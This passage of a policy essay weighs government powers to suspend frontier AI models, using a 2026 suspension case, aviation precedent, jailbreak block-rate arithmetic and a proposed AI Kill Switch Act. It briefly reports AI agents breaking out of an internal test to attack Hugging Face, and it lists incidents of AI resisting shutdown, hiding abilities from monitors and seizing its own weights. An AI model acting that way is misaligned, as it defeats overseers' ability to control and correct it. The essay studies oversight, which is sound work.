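The figure also doesn't mean that four out of five harmful systems needed an off switch, because the study doesn't count withdrawing a system after the harm is complete as a stop, and some of the harms, such as a fatal car crash, were over in seconds. Stops that prevented harm are also less likely to be in the database. The larger gap for a government deciding whether to suspend a model is that the database collects harm done by AI, so it can't show how often officials stop a safe system, and nobody has good data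 on that error.

Perez surveyed 40 laws, standards and company policies and found seven with binding rules on stopping AI systems: the EU's AI Act, a California law, two sets of Chinese measures, two Korean laws and a Vietnamese law. The survey covers only instruments written for AI, so it leaves out general powers such as export controls. Vietnam's law divides duties between developers and the authorities most completely. After a serious incident, developers must fix, suspend or recall the system, and the authorities can order a suspension themselves. None of the 40 instruments fully specifies when a system may return to use.

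### Bringing a model back

Aviation has better rules for deciding when to stop and restore a system. The US Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX on March 13, 2019, after two fatal crashes and before anyone had established the cause. It set no date for the aircraft's return. In November 2020 it lifted the ban and published a list of repairs each aircraft needed before flying again. Perez describes the stages as detection, halt, investigation, repair, validation and conditional return. These stages cover practical questions that the June order left open, such as what the company must fix and who checks the repair.

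Fable 5's return went through similar stages, but Anthropic had to negotiate them. Officials reportedly asked for guardrails that nobody could bypass. No developer can meet that condition, so enforcing it would in effect ban the model permanently.

Officials can't copy the aviation standard exactly. An engineer can show that an aircraft no longer has a particular fault, but blocking one jailbreak is little evidence that a model will resist the next. It would be more realistic to test whether the repaired model gives attackers much that they couldn't get elsewhere. Under that test alone, however, one dangerous model on the market could justify the release of another. Officials could also set a fixed minimum, such as requiring that independent experts search for a set number of hours without finding a universal jailbreak.

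A block rate is also easy to misread. Anthropic's new classifier stops the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases. If exactly 1% of attempts got through, and each attempt were independent, someone who tried 100 times would get through at least once with a probability of 63%:

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

Anthropic says the answers that get past the safeguards contain too little detail to help an attacker, so the chance of getting one is not the chance of a successful attack. A rule based on block rates should still specify how many attempts testers get.

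Perez proposes that emergency orders give reasons, state the conditions for resuming service and name who certifies that the company has met them. An order would expire after a short period unless officials showed again that it was necessary. The expiry date is probably the most valuable of these rules, because the harm from a suspension grows every day, while officials have more time to test whether the danger is real.

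Some of the harm from a ban can continue after it ends. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the Interior Department ordered a six-month halt to deepwater drilling. A court blocked the order because the order treated every rig as equally dangerous, and the department issued a new one with the same effect. Drilling rigs left the Gulf of Mexico, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt. Similarly, a software company that rebuilds its product around a rival model during a suspension may not switch back afterward.

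### A power to block, and a plan to slow down

Two days before the June order, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked for the government to have the power to stop dangerous models. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes mandatory testing of every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Qualified third parties would test for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The testers could work for a government agency like the FAA, or for private organisations that the government licenses and inspects. If the testers found an unacceptable risk, the government could block the model's release or reverse it. Amodei would limit this power to the four risks and add protections against favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

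This would have made the June order harder to issue, because officials would have needed an outside assessment of Fable 5. What is known of the Amazon report suggests that such an assessment would probably not have supported a total ban. But the essay doesn't define its hardest term, "unacceptable", and a developer that can choose its private tester may look for a lenient one. The FAA model also has weaknesses, since the agency certified the 737 MAX and was the last of the world's main aviation regulators to ground it.

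By September Amodei wanted to slow development as well. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that companies should improve their models' capabilities more slowly, so that safety work can keep up. He was worried that AI was speeding up its own development, and that a more capable system behaving like the agents that attacked Hugging Face could do much greater damage. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* sets out his plan:

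- Each frontier company gives a permanent team of outside evaluators the same kind of access as its employees.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Amodei said the plan did not mean halting training. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported him the same day, and Altman promised to admit evaluators too. According to the newsletter essay *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and China's state-run Global Times called the plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI.

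The embedded evaluators would help most with deciding whether to stop a model. They could check whether a company follows its stated safety practices without waiting for an incident, and Amodei would let them publish their findings. But their access would depend on a contract, so a company could end it if they became inconvenient. Perez adds that a slower pace does not determine who may intervene when a model already in use causes harm.

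Amodei followed up in November with proposed principles for legislation. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* says Amodei presents them as a minimum, but objects that even Anthropic's best practices are woefully inadequate. If he is right, a law modelled on those practices would require too little.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, have proposed an emergency power in the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026). The bill would cover AI systems whose computing power cost more than $100 million, if the company offering them earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. The company would have to be able to stop the model from answering, cut off users, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down.

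The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these steps after a "covered incident". That means one of four things:

- The system interferes with a lawful instruction to shut down.
- It behaves in a way its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of economic damage.
- It hides an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
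- It escapes human control, for example by gaining unauthorised access to its own weights.

The response would have to be proportionate. The company would preserve the weights and records, notify users and confirm that it had complied, and the department would verify its compliance. The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider. An appeals court could also review the order, which would stay in force in the meantime.

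The bill would not have covered the Amazon report, because researchers had found a weakness but nobody had suffered the harm it describes. Requiring actual harm keeps officials from shutting down a model over a minor finding, but they would also have to wait for an incident even if they had excellent evidence that one was coming.

The exemption for testing is more worrying. The bill does not count incidents during "structured testing", and OpenAI's agents were in an internal test when they broke out and attacked Hugging Face. The government could argue that the exemption ended when the agents left the controlled environment, but Congress should write that into the bill.

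The fine for defying an order, up to $20 million a day, may be too small. Anthropic earned that much in under three hours in the third quarter of 2026. The government could also ask a court to enforce the order, which would probably worry a company more than the fine. The bill sets no time limit on an order and no conditions for restoring the system.

| Proposal | What would justify action | Who would decide | Rule for restoring service |
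|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, June | An unacceptable risk in one of four areas | The government, after a third-party assessment | Not specified |
| Amodei, September | Progress beyond agreed limits | Mainly the companies, with outside evaluators | Not the plan's purpose |
| AI Kill Switch Act | An incident that has already happened | The Secretary of Homeland Security | None, though the company can appeal |
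| Perez | Serious and imminent harm | The agency that oversees the system | Expiry date, stated conditions and a named certifier |

Perez would direct his emergency power at companies that supply computing, host models or connect agents to other services. A single AI agent may depend on several of these companies. If the developer stops the model, the agent's last instructions may still go through, and another company's server may keep running the rest of the agent's software. The Kill Switch Act does not clearly address this, because its orders go to the company that offers the system.

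### Published thresholds and narrower orders

If a government published a threshold before a model's release, the developer would know what could get the model stopped. The Cato Institute criticises the June order on this ground, arguing that people should know the rules in advance and that officials should treat like cases alike. A published threshold could, for example, forbid general sale if testers get the model to complete a simulated network attack in more than one of 20 attempts with its safeguards switched on.

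Chance makes even this clear rule unreliable. A model that succeeds exactly 5% of the time would fail the test about one time in four, so officials would need to run many more attempts before stopping a product on this basis. The government could publish the now-classified standard and still keep the tasks secret so that developers can't train their models to pass them.

Officials can also restrict just part of a service. In 2023 the US road safety regulator recalled about two million Teslas over their Autosteer feature. Tesla changed the software remotely, and every car stayed on the road. The equivalent for Fable 5 would have been to send more security-related requests to Opus 4.8, or to accept such requests only from customers who had verified their identity.

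A narrower order makes false alarms cheaper. Suppose that, in the earlier example, blocking only security requests costs a tenth as much as a full suspension and averts 80% of the harm:

5.2 × 0.1 ÷ 0.8 = 0.65

The harm in a severe case would then have to exceed only 0.65 times the cost of a full suspension, instead of 5.2 times. But a restriction by function depends on the developer's filters. If someone finds a universal jailbreak, those filters have failed, and officials may have to suspend the whole model or limit it to trusted users.

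### Licensing, capture and favouritism

A power to block dangerous models could become a licence requirement for every model. If a developer released a major model every two months and each one needed a 30-day review, the developer would spend half the year waiting for officials. A small company might run out of money while it waited.

Large developers may benefit from such rules because they can afford the tests. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that Amodei's June proposal would renew accusations that Anthropic wanted to lock in its dominance. The Kill Switch Act avoids much of this problem by exempting companies with less revenue, but a small company can also build a dangerous model.

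The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that limiting access could concentrate power in a few companies and agencies and draw money away from repairing vulnerable systems. It notes that the Trump administration proposed cutting $700 million from the government's main civilian cybersecurity agency for 2027. Stronger defences would reduce the harm from any model, including foreign ones that Washington can't stop. But a short restriction can give defenders some time to make repairs.

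Political favouritism is the most serious fear, because the government already had a public quarrel with Anthropic. Rozenshtein writes that Hegseth celebrated the June order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel the company, and that officials reportedly had no plans to restrict comparable models from others. This doesn't prove the order was political, but it gave Anthropic's rivals reason to wonder whether they could avoid similar restrictions by making their models safe or by staying loyal to the government.

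Favouritism would also make the decisions less accurate. Suppose reviewers flag 60% of minor jailbreaks, instead of 20%, when the report concerns a company the government dislikes. They would flag 1,140 minor reports and the same 90 severe ones, so only about 7% of flags would be correct. To justify suspending a model after a flag, the harm in a severe case would have to exceed 13.7 times the harm caused by a suspension, up from 5.2 times.

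All of these risks remain without a statute. Froman argues in *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* that officials who lack a statute stretch tools such as export controls and supply-chain designations, which leaves companies exposed to every change of policy.

### The case for discretion in an emergency

There is still a good argument for letting the executive act first. An attack on a power grid could spread within hours, long before a third party finished an assessment. Officials may have intelligence they can't show the developer. Congress can't foresee every danger. Amodei himself opposed detailed rules in 2023 and 2024 because they might have missed the most important risks. The FAA grounded the 737 MAX with immediate effect on early evidence, and people could have died if it had waited for proof.

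This argument is strongest when harm is happening or imminent. On June 12 the government had a report of a technique, and it has never publicly identified an attack that used the technique. Its 90-minute deadline also left no time for a second test.

A statute could allow officials to stop a model immediately for perhaps three days. To extend the stop, they would have to show test results to an independent reviewer, in secret if necessary, and tell the developer what it must fix. The government would lose almost nothing under this rule in a real emergency. In the Fable 5 case, it would have had to produce its evidence by June 15.
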